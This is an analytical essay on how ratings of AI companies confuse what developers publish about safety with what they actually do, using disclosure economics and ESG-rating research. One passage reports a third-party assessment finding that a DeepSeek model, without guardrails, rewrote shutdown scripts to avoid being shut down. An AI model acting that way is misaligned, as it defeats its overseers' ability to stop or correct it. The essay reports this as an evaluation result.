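# Measuring what AI companies do for safety versus what they publish about it

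## What ratings of AI companies measure

Several organisations publish ratings of how well AI companies manage the risks of the systems they build. One of the best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. A panel of six outside experts graded seven companies from A+ to F, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), failed. Alongside the grades, the institute acknowledged that its index rewards companies for governing themselves and sharing information, which it described as "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on their own safety rules.

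That is odd to read next to a failing grade for safety, and the institute explained the difficulty in its section on limitations. Its evidence was mostly public documents whose contents the companies chose, so the graders struggled to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. A company that tests its models carefully and keeps the results private looks much like one that never tests. The opposite problem also arose, because the institute could not verify what companies claimed and had to assume that their official reports were true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats both caveats, although reviewers of that edition also received a briefing on Chinese rules.

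The two Fs may still be right. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each got only a D for "current harms", where much of the evidence came from outsiders' tests of the models and publishing habits should matter less. The problem also extends beyond China. In 2026 the lowest score went to Mistral, a French company that did not answer the institute's survey. It remains unclear how much of a grade like DeepSeek's reflects what the company does and how much reflects what it publishes.

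### Practice, disclosure and audience

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the risks of its AI systems, whether or not outsiders can see it. Safety disclosure is what the developer tells others about that work. A rater with no access to the company has to infer the practice from the disclosure.

Ratings of AI companies rely mostly on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such a policy, none of them Chinese. A system card (or model card) is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. The most closely watched of those tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether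 a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Anyone can download and test the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can examine it even if the developer publishes nothing about safety. They still learn little about what the developer did before release. Open release also makes it less clear who is responsible for which safety measures. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the 2026 index penalises open developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls.

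It also matters whether a company discloses information to the public, to a regulator, or to an auditor under contract. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Zhipu AI reported a written policy of notifying a regulator, and nobody else, if a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. Its answer is the only evidence for that policy. OpenAI and xAI both answered that they had no written requirement to notify any outside body. On this item, Zhipu AI, which was graded F, reported a stricter rule than OpenAI, which was graded C, and public documents alone might not have revealed this difference.

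*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as an outsider's check of a developer's safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside assessments do not meet that standard, because they rely on public information and public products. When developers do give assessors access, they can influence the scope, timing and outputs of the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of publication: no public information, a statement only that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A company could therefore undergo a thorough review, publish nothing, and get no credit for it from a rater who relies on public documents.

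Companies sometimes have good reasons to tell different audiences different things. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details, such as which employees can use internal models, with regulators and trusted third parties.

### Four cases

For each item in a rating, a company either does it or doesn't, and either publishes it or doesn't. A rater who relies on public documents gets the following results.

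| | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| **Practised** | Rating about right | Rating too low |
| **Not practised** | Rating too high | Rating about right |

OpenAI's outside testing of o3, a 2025 model, is an example of work that a company both did and published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given early versions to the American and British government AI safety institutes and to private groups including METR and Apollo Research. It reported findings in the o3 system card, but it had the final say over the card's contents, so the card may not include all of them.

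DeepSeek did some safety work that graders could not yet read about. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, includes a safety report describing a filter on DeepSeek's own service. The filter matches users' queries against a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to a second model, which checks the answer against eleven written standards. On an in-house set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, the filter cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%. Some of the report's other benchmark results date from April 2025, three months before DeepSeek received the F. But DeepSeek added detail on safety in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and the reviewed paper did not appear in *Nature* until September 17 (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

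Earlier publication probably would not have rescued the grade, because DeepSeek's report covers whether the model gives harmful or offensive answers, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. The evidence that DeepSeek did unpublished work on dangerous capabilities is much weaker. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, relays a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of such risks and kept the results to itself.

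DeepSeek has since allowed some evidence of this kind to be published. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and it had no veto over the findings. Some of the findings are unflattering. For example, without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down. Concordia AI tested the model through its programming interface, so the results describe the model but not DeepSeek's internal procedures.

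Meta's conduct undercut its published whistleblowing policy. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought the policy was of reasonable quality, but found that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A rating based only on the policy would have been too high.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no independent outside tests of dangerous capabilities in Grok 3 before release. It therefore had no such tests to publish, and a low mark was fair. But the institute knew about the lack of testing only because xAI answered the question. DeepSeek did not return the survey, and it received the same score as xAI for risk assessment, 0.

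Companies' answers don't always fit neatly into a table cell. Zhipu AI ticked "yes" when the same survey asked about outside testing before release, but explained that it *intended* to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name. It also described its safety framework as published, with implementation in progress, while the institute was still urging it to publish the framework it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI and xAI chose the same "in progress" option for their frameworks. Outsiders can't easily tell which parts of such a framework a company already follows.

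### Who relies on the grades

Regulators, investors, buyers, company staff and campaigners all have reasons to consult these ratings, and an error harms each of them differently. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much companies disclose about their models. European lawmakers drew on its first edition for the transparency requirements in the EU AI Act, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). If a regulator mistakes good documentation for good practice, it may write rules that produce more documentation, or inspect the wrong companies. An investor who makes the same mistake will underestimate the chance of an expensive accident.

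Wrong grades can also mislead corporate buyers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as a reason to question vendors' governance. A buyer who trusts a wrong grade may put a poorly tested model in front of customers or turn down a better one. Wrong grades also lead campaigners to focus their limited attention on the wrong companies.

The effect on staff may matter most, because staff can change what the company does for safety. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". That is good news if employees use a poor grade to argue for more testing, but less so if the company responds by assigning someone to improve the paperwork, which is cheaper and can raise the grade. Wan and colleagues report that companies in the 2025 transparency index gained an average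 of almost 10 points out of 100 in the weeks after they saw their initial scores, mostly by clarifying or updating their disclosures.

### The case for grading disclosure

Raters have reason to grade what companies publish as well as what they do, because outsiders cannot hold a company to commitments they cannot see. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding pledges to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers could do this because the pledges were public. A company that had the same rule only in an internal memo could have dropped it without anyone outside noticing.

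Publishing a safety framework also lets people other than the regulator compare it with what the company does. That comparison can matter legally, because California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

Disclosure also has a scientific use. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that without a norm of sharing this work publicly, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. Wan and colleagues call transparency about companies' practices "an essential public good". A company that publishes bears the burden and the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so companies will probably publish too little unless somebody rewards them for it, for example through ratings.

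So a developer that tests well and publishes nothing deserves some deduction, but the size should depend on whom it told privately. The argument requires that someone who can act on the information has it, and a regulator or an auditor is a better recipient than the public for details that would help an attacker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that confidential review can also make developers less averse to scrutiny, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that a review with no public trace provides no public accountability. Partial credit for confidential disclosure seems about right if the rater can confirm that the disclosure happened.

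### Transparency scores and safety scores

A transparency score measures how much a company tells the public, while a safety score is supposed to measure how well the company controls the risks of its systems. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the item on public training datasets reads "Not disclosed" and has a score of 0, which is correct as a measure of transparency. In a safety score, a 0 for an undisclosed test would be a guess about what happened inside the company.

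*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) warns readers not to treat it as a measure of responsibility, because it awards points for being transparent about an item, not for responsible practice behind it. It also warns that companies may game the index, and of "transparency-washing", since more openness does not guarantee more responsible development. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies revealed information they had previously kept private, which they could do without changing how they tested their models.

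The same companies can also rank differently on the two kinds of score. IBM got 95 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index and xAI got 14. IBM's points include full marks for disclosing its training data and computing resources, but those disclosures reveal little about whether its models are safe. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in its index that year and gave DeepSeek a failing grade, while Wan and colleagues place both in a middle group with an average of 36.

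Part of the reason is that DeepSeek discloses much more about some topics than others. It earned 44% of the available points on computing resources, where Anthropic and OpenAI earned none, but almost nothing on what happens to its models after release. Chinese companies therefore do publish some information, but they generally seem to disclose little about safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese releases, though SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have tested in private.

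The Future of Life Institute's index scores companies on both what they publish and what they do. Ten of its 37 indicators in 2026 sit under "information sharing", and four more assess published safety frameworks. Other parts aim to measure practice. The stated focus for risk assessment is on tests that companies have carried out, but the graders learn about many of those tests from system cards and survey answers. The institute then averages the six domain scores into a single letter grade. Its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between leaders and stragglers to "limited disclosure", weak evidence of systematic safety processes, and uneven use of robust evaluations. A reader who sees only the letter grade cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed.

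## What a company's silence says about its practice

When a company has published nothing about whether it runs a safety test, a rater still has to enter a score. A zero treats that silence as evidence that the company doesn't run the test. Economists have a well-known argument for reading silence this way, but it requires conditions that AI companies often don't meet. Without those conditions, the right score depends on what share of the companies that run the test also publish that they do.

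### Why silence could mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He can reveal as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because if it held any apples he could have earned more by saying so. If he says that it holds at least six, they conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that his words allow, so he does best to give the exact number.

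The same logic applies when there are many sellers. The best seller discloses to stand out. That lowers the average quality of the silent sellers, which gives the second-best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. The result holds even without competition or reputation. Grossman derived it for a monopolist who will never meet his customers again and so has the strongest motive to mislead them.

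In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything relevant. If AI companies behaved like this, the developer with the best biological-weapons evaluation would publish it, its closest rival would follow, and a rater could safely give a zero to any company still silent.

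### Where the argument breaks down

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind unravelling. Among other things, disclosure must be free, sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that publishing the count costs the seller the value of 20 apples. Sellers with anywhere from 0 to 39 apples now stay silent. Buyers value a box with no published count at 20 apples, the average for that group, which is also what a seller with 40 apples would have left after paying to disclose. If disclosure costs 50 apples or more, nobody discloses. Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that the threshold rises with the cost but falls when the information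 is more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm.

One reason an AI company may stay silent is that publishing can help its rivals. Detailed test reports can reveal trade secrets, and even a warning without details can reveal progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a hazard. If the laboratory publishes, a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when that happens, so it has more reason to keep quiet.

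In Ding's worked example, 28% of the less advanced laboratories that find a hazard publish it, compared with 18% of the advanced ones, although both groups have the same evidence of danger. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, but the lower rate among advanced laboratories follows from the assumption that leaders lose more by publishing. Silence about a hazard is then slightly more common among the advanced laboratories, which is the opposite of what happens with the apples.

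Legal and political risks also discourage companies from publishing. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. A published test showing that a company knew about a risk could help a plaintiff. The institute also reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. It does not attribute the order to anything Anthropic had published, but other developers could reasonably conclude that evidence of dangerous capabilities attracts government attention. US officials also allege that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. An evaluation showing that Chinese models are good at cyberattacks could add to those suspicions.

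Outsiders can't see how large these costs are for a particular company. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this situation, with each company's cost of disclosure known only to itself. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they estimated that costs were high on average and varied a lot between firms. If AI companies are similar, silence could come from a company with poor results and low costs or from one with good results and high costs. The paper also shows that unravelling to full disclosure can still happen at moderate costs when very bad outcomes are common enough, since a company will bear the cost of showing that it isn't hiding one. That might apply to the most severe AI risks, but only if customers or regulators worry about them.

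Silence can also persist when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information to release. In the apple example, suppose disclosure costs nothing, but half the sellers never counted their apples and cannot prove it. Sellers who counted fewer than about 41 apples can then stay silent and pass for sellers who never counted. If only a tenth of sellers never counted, the threshold drops to about 24.

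An AI developer that never ran a dangerous-capability evaluation has failed at what the rater wants to measure, whereas the seller who never counted did nothing wrong, and his box is as good as the average. Forcing companies to publish their results could make this worse. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose every finding. Under the same rule, an AI developer might prefer not to find out whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

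Unravelling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which fails because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "We test our models rigorously" has the same defect. A careless company can say it as easily as a careful one, so a rater learns almost nothing from it. Grossman's remedy is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. This costs the maker of a bad product more. A bounty for anyone who breaks a model's safeguards works a little like that. But no company could credibly promise to compensate the victims of a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets.

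Finally, silence is informative only if somebody penalises it. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants did not usually post their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to, and that sellers can keep quiet if customers don't notice or don't understand what is missing. Few people who choose a chatbot ask about its biological-weapons evaluation. Where regulators also don't expect companies to publish one, a company loses very little by staying silent, and the process that would make silence informative never starts.

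### Putting a number on silence

How much should a rater infer from silence? Suppose that a share p of companies run a certain test, and that a share q of those companies publish it. Assume for now that nobody claims a test they did not run. The chance that a silent company runs the test is then:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

The top line counts companies that run the test and keep quiet about it, and the bottom line counts all silent companies.

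Among 100 companies in a place where publication is normal, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, 50 run the test and 45 of those publish it. Only 5 of the 55 silent companies (9%) run the test, so a rater who gives every silent company a zero is usually right. Where publication is rare, with the same p but q = 0.1, 50 of 100 companies still run the test but only 5 publish it. In that case 45 of the 95 silent companies (47%) run the test, and a rater who gives them all a zero is wrong almost half the time.

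The error also affects averages. If a published test scores 1 and silence scores 0, the first group averages 0.45 and the second 0.05. The first group appears nine times better, although half the companies in each group run the test.

The answer also depends heavily on p, as the table shows.

| Chance that a silent company runs the test | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.9** | 47% | 82% | 89% |
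| **p = 0.5** | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| **p = 0.1** | 1% | 5% | 9% |

If nearly every developer runs a test because it is cheap and useful, a company's silence is only weak evidence that it doesn't, even where most developers publish their results. A company that says nothing about an expensive, rarely run test probably doesn't run it, regardless of how often other developers publish. So a rater should treat silence about a long trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology as stronger evidence that the work wasn't done than silence about a basic check for harmful answers.

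Suppose that 30% of the companies that don't run the test claim that they do. In the group with q = 0.9, 45 companies make a true claim and 15 make a false one, so 75% of claims are true. The group's average score rises to 0.60, which is above the true rate of 0.5. With q = 0.1, there are still 15 false claims but only 5 true ones, so just 25% of claims are true. Claims are less reliable where publication is rare because few of the companies that run the test say so. In practice, fewer companies would probably make false claims there, because a company gains less from a false claim when nobody expects it to publish anything.

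### Do companies publish little because they do little?

These examples assume that practice is equally common in both groups, which may not be true. Companies may publish little because they have little worth publishing, and where nobody requires them to publish tests, perhaps nobody requires them to run any. If p is also 0.1 in the group with q = 0.1, a silent company has only a 9% chance of following the practice, and the zeros are about as accurate as in the group that publishes freely.

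A subtler form of the objection is that some companies may run a test badly and keep quiet because the report would embarrass them. Suppose that half of the 50 companies that run the test do it thoroughly and half do it carelessly, and that 18% of the thorough ones publish but only 2% of the careless ones do. The overall q is still 0.1, and 47% of silent companies still run the test, but only about 22% run it thoroughly. Even 22% is too high for a zero to be a fair estimate, and a rater could enter a range instead.

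Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and those four companies also received the four lowest overall scores. They may have stayed silent because they had little good to report, or scored low partly because they stayed silent, and the scores alone can't show which. xAI had answered the survey in 2025, and it fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The institute advised it to build a substantial safety team because there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". That may well be good advice, but the institute inferred that xAI lacks such a team from having seen no evidence of one.

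A count of publications doesn't show how many companies run a test, because it measures the share that run it multiplied by the share of those that publish. If 5% of companies publish a test, it could be that half of all companies run it and a tenth of those publish, so 47% of the silent companies run it. It could also be that only 5% run it and all of them publish, so none of the silent companies do. SemiAnalysis's count of safety disclosures for Chinese releases has this limitation. To tell which explanation is right, a rater needs an estimate of the share of companies running the test that doesn't depend on what they decide to publish.

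Ding suggests comparing voluntary public warnings with confidential logs of mandatory evaluations that a regulator or outside evaluator holds. The logs would show how many companies had run a test, and the public record would show how many had published it. A random sample of companies would be enough to estimate p for a whole group, and the auditor would not need to reveal any individual result.

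A new law requiring companies to publish their tests could also help show whether silent companies had been testing. If companies promptly release reports of tests they ran before anyone proposed the rule, then those that tested rarely published the results. If all the tests date from after the rule, companies probably seldom tested before it. Ding cautions that a mandate may also change which tests companies choose to run, so the dates of the tests matter more than the number of reports.

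*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could supply some of the missing data, even if they publish no findings, by naming the developer, the purpose and the dates of a review. Such announcements might also lead to more disclosure, because a company can no longer pretend that it has nothing to report once its review is public knowledge. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has information.

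Comparing how much a company publishes on different topics gives weaker evidence. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The researchers found no public information for 198 of 1,350 items, and the gaps cluster in safety and in how agents interact with their surroundings. If a company publishes plenty about its product and nothing about safety, general secrecy is a poor explanation for the difference. But publishing safety results carries a particular legal risk, so a company might test carefully and still not publish what it finds.

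### Publishing for the score

Ratings also change what companies publish. When a rater scores silence as zero, a company that already runs a test gains by publishing it, which raises q and makes the zero more accurate for companies that stay silent. The Future of Life Institute uses this incentive openly. It scores companies partly on whether they answer its survey, and when five companies answered in late 2025, it called this "a win for transparency". In 2026 it advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to each publish a full safety framework.

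The incentive works only on companies that care about the grade. A developer whose customers and regulators never look at the index has little reason to respond, so its q stays low while its competitors' rises. The gap between their scores can then widen even if no company changes its safety practices.

Companies that do care may also be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose that in the group with q = 0.9, the share of companies without the practice that claim to have it rises from 30% to 60%. The average score then climbs from 0.60 to 0.75 without any company running an extra test, while the chance that a claim is true falls from 75% to 60%.

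A company can also improve its score without lying. In Milgrom's model, a salesman whose buyer can absorb only a few facts reports the most favourable ones. A rater who reads a handful of results from each developer should expect the same. Companies may also shift effort towards what the rating covers. Dranove and Jin cite hospital report cards that encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and theoretical work in which firms improve the quality they must disclose and cut back on the rest. In AI, the equivalent would be a longer safety framework and fewer people to carry it out. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The institute's rating may not be the main cause of the fuller frameworks, since legal deadlines in the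 US and Europe were also approaching.

Larger rewards for disclosure don't necessarily reduce risk, even if every report is true. In Ding's example, a higher reward raises the share of advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding from 18% to 33%, and the share of other laboratories that do so from 28% to 50%. But the rival speeds up after every warning instead of 61% of them, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could publish warnings. Keeping the lower reward and adding a confidential channel works much better. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and almost a third of each group reports its findings to defenders, publicly or privately.

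Giving credit for confidential reports could defeat their purpose, though. If a company's published score rises whenever it makes a confidential report, competitors can learn from the score what the channel was supposed to hide. Crediting a company for having a working channel, which an auditor can confirm, would be safer than crediting it for each report.

Simpler grades might also persuade some silent companies to take part. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, shows that a certifier can often convey more information with a pass or fail than with exact scores. A mediocre firm that would avoid an exact score will accept a pass that better firms also receive, and its participation adds more information than the simpler grade loses. A developer that refuses to publish its evaluations might let an auditor confirm that it runs them. The rater would then know that the evaluations exist,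 though it would learn less about their quality than from published results.

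## Evidence from industries where performance can be checked

A rater needs a record of what a company does, kept outside the company's control, to work out what its silence means. Few such records exist for AI, but some other industries have had them for decades. American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, and insurers log injured workers' claims. Researchers have compared records like these with what companies publish.

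Much of the research concerns ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Investors use these ratings to choose shares. ESG raters, like AI safety raters, depend heavily on what companies report, and they don't agree on what a good score should mean.

### Reports and pollution

Companies that perform better sometimes disclose more. *Revisiting the Relation between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, a 2008 paper by Peter Clarkson and colleagues, examined 191 American firms in five heavily polluting industries: pulp and paper, chemicals, oil and gas, metals and mining, and utilities. It scored each firm's voluntary environmental disclosures with an index based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used reporting standard. Firms that were cleaner according to the federal Toxics Release Inventory disclosed more.

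The index gave most of its points to claims that a heavily polluting firm could not easily copy, such as emissions figures, and few to statements of commitment. Firms whose environmental reputation was under threat tended to make vaguer claims. A rater who only counted pages could have missed this difference.

These firms also had good reason to be honest, because anyone could compare their reports with a public inventory that the law required them to complete. An AI developer that describes its internal tests rarely faces such a check. A rater also cannot assume that the result holds elsewhere. When Clarkson, Overell and Chapple studied 51 Australian firms in 2011, the heavier polluters disclosed more, perhaps because they had more to explain.

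In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel tested environmental ratings from the firm KLD, which rated companies separately on "strengths" and "concerns". Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more regulations, but strengths predicted neither. Many of the concerns, such as fines and heavy emissions, can be observed from outside the company. The strengths included management systems and recycling programmes, which are closer to what a safety framework describes.

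### Ratings that reward reporting

Large companies can afford staff to collect data and answer questionnaires. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, examined the ESG ratings that Thomson Reuters sold as ASSET4. Companies scored higher if they were larger, had more resources for providing ESG data, and had more data available. Drempetic and colleagues ask whether the rating favours companies that can afford to report. The correlation with size doesn't answer that question, since a large company may also be able to afford better environmental practice.

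Later work supports the basic pattern but complicates the explanation. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) found that the bias persisted in the data that succeeded ASSET4. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (Gregory, 2024) found that larger firms scored higher with every agency, but by different amounts. Within many combinations of agency and industry, size made no significant difference. The advantage therefore depends partly on how an agency builds its score, which the agency can change.

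*ESG Performance and Disclosure* (Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl, 2019) compared how much ESG data companies publish with a rating of their ESG performance. It used 4,084 observations from 2015 to 2018 on companies worth more than about $700 million in six countries. Bloomberg's disclosure score (0.1 to 100) counts only the amount of data published. Sustainalytics' ranking (0 to 100) is supposed to show how well a company performs relative to its industry. Across the whole sample, each extra point of disclosure went with a ranking 1.3 points higher.

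| Country | Average disclosure score | Average quality ranking | Ranking points per extra point of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 50 | 80 | 0.85 |
| **United Kingdom** | 43 | 68 | 1.12 |
| **Australia** | 38 | 60 | 1.17 |
| **United States** | 31 | 46 | 1.34 |
| **Japan** | 37 | 41 | 1.45 |
| **Switzerland** | 43 | 66 | 1.48 |

Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker where laws or investors push every company to disclose, because disclosure then no longer distinguishes the good ones. France fits this explanation, since it requires institutional investors to report how they consider ESG issues, but French companies also rank so high on average that extra disclosure has less room to raise them. The other countries offer less support. The difference between Britain and the United States just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Japan copied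 Britain's code for investors but has a steeper slope than the United States, although the Japanese code doesn't cover many large shareholders.

A bigger problem is that Sustainalytics counts disclosure as part of quality, so the two scores would rise together even if disclosure were unrelated to how companies behave. Defending an AI safety index on the grounds that it agrees with a transparency index would be circular in the same way.

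Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues also found that companies with higher disclosure and quality scores had less volatile share prices, an outcome neither score includes. The coefficient for disclosure was almost three times the one for quality, which they took as a sign that companies benefit mainly from disclosing more. But the quality rankings are much more spread out than the disclosure scores, so a one-point difference in quality means less. After adjusting for spread, disclosure's advantage falls to about 1.4 times in the full sample and disappears in the American one. The data therefore don't show whether investors respond more to openness or to conduct.

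### Why raters disagree

Users could trust a score more if several raters reached it independently. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) obtained the 709 indicators behind six ESG ratings and compared the raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' overall scores averaged 0.54 and was as low as 0.38, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. One ESG rater could place a company in its top tenth while another rated it below average.

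Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories to find out why the raters disagreed. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing differently. For example, one rater may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from raters covering different topics. Differences in how raters weighted the topics accounted for only 6%, so adjusting the weights would resolve very little of the disagreement.

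Some of the disagreements concerned simple facts. Whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board should be easy to find out, yet the correlation between raters for that category was 0.59. On lobbying, two of the raters tended to reach opposite conclusions. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An expert who grades an AI developer on several topics could make the same mistake by reading a vague framework generously because the developer's published research is good.

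*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that raters disagreed more about a company when it published more. The study used 30,700 annual observations of 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, with scores out of 100 from at least two of three agencies. The agencies' scores for a typical company had a standard deviation of 12.3 points. When a company's disclosure rose by one standard deviation, this disagreement grew by about 1.4 points, or 11%.

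Rating agencies also disagreed more after countries made ESG reporting compulsory. This makes it less likely that some other change within the companies explains the result, although much of the evidence comes from a few countries. For example, after the software company Workday's sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98, one agency raised the company's environmental rating, another lowered it and a third left it unchanged.

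Christensen and colleagues explain this partly by how raters treat silence. Analysts told them that if a single company says nothing about an issue that matters in its industry, they assume its performance is bad. If few companies in the industry disclose anything about it, they assume the issue is unimportant and give the company an average score. Raters who share these habits will agree about silent companies even when they are wrong. Similarly, two AI safety raters who each give a developer zero for an unpublished test don't confirm each other's judgement, because neither knows whether the developer ran it.

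Once a company publishes a figure, raters have to decide whether it is good. They can easily agree that a workplace safety policy exists, but not on how many injuries are too many. *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, the American Accounting Association's summary of the study's published 2022 version, describes outcomes as more open to subjective interpretation than inputs. That gives a rater who wants consistent scores a reason to prefer policies, even though outcomes matter more. In his essay *ESG*, Serafeim points out that ESG measurement has mostly covered activities.

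The problem may shrink as a field matures. Corporate governance has had established codes for much longer than environmental and social reporting has, and in most of the tests by Christensen and colleagues, governance disclosure had no significant effect on disagreement. Raters need to agree to some extent on what good practice is before more disclosure can bring their scores closer together.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores still carry useful information, especially about stock returns, even though raters disagree. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

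### Responsibility that companies don't announce

Some companies have less to report because their country's laws or customs already require what companies elsewhere do voluntarily. *Implicit and explicit CSR* (Matten and Moon, 2008) uses this idea to explain why corporate social responsibility looks different in the United States and Europe. It distinguishes explicit responsibility, the policies a company chooses and describes as its own contribution to society, from implicit responsibility, which is what laws, customs and shared expectations require of companies in general.

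An American employer that offers generous health insurance can put it in a responsibility report, while a European employer that pays compulsory contributions to a national health system has nothing to announce, because every competitor pays them too. An index that counts voluntary programmes would score the American employer higher even if both workforces had equally good care.

The Future of Life Institute's caveat about Chinese regulation points to a similar difference. But Matten and Moon classify kinds of responsibility without measuring how well each works, and a legal duty may be weak or unenforced. Their distinction is a reason for a rater to check what the law requires and whether anyone enforces it, but not to assume that a company that publishes little is complying.

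Bjørn-Tore Blindheim proposed refining the framework to account for variation within a country and the influence of individual managers, according to Social Science Space's *CSR* (2012). A rater who gave every company in a country the same allowance for implicit responsibility would miss those differences.

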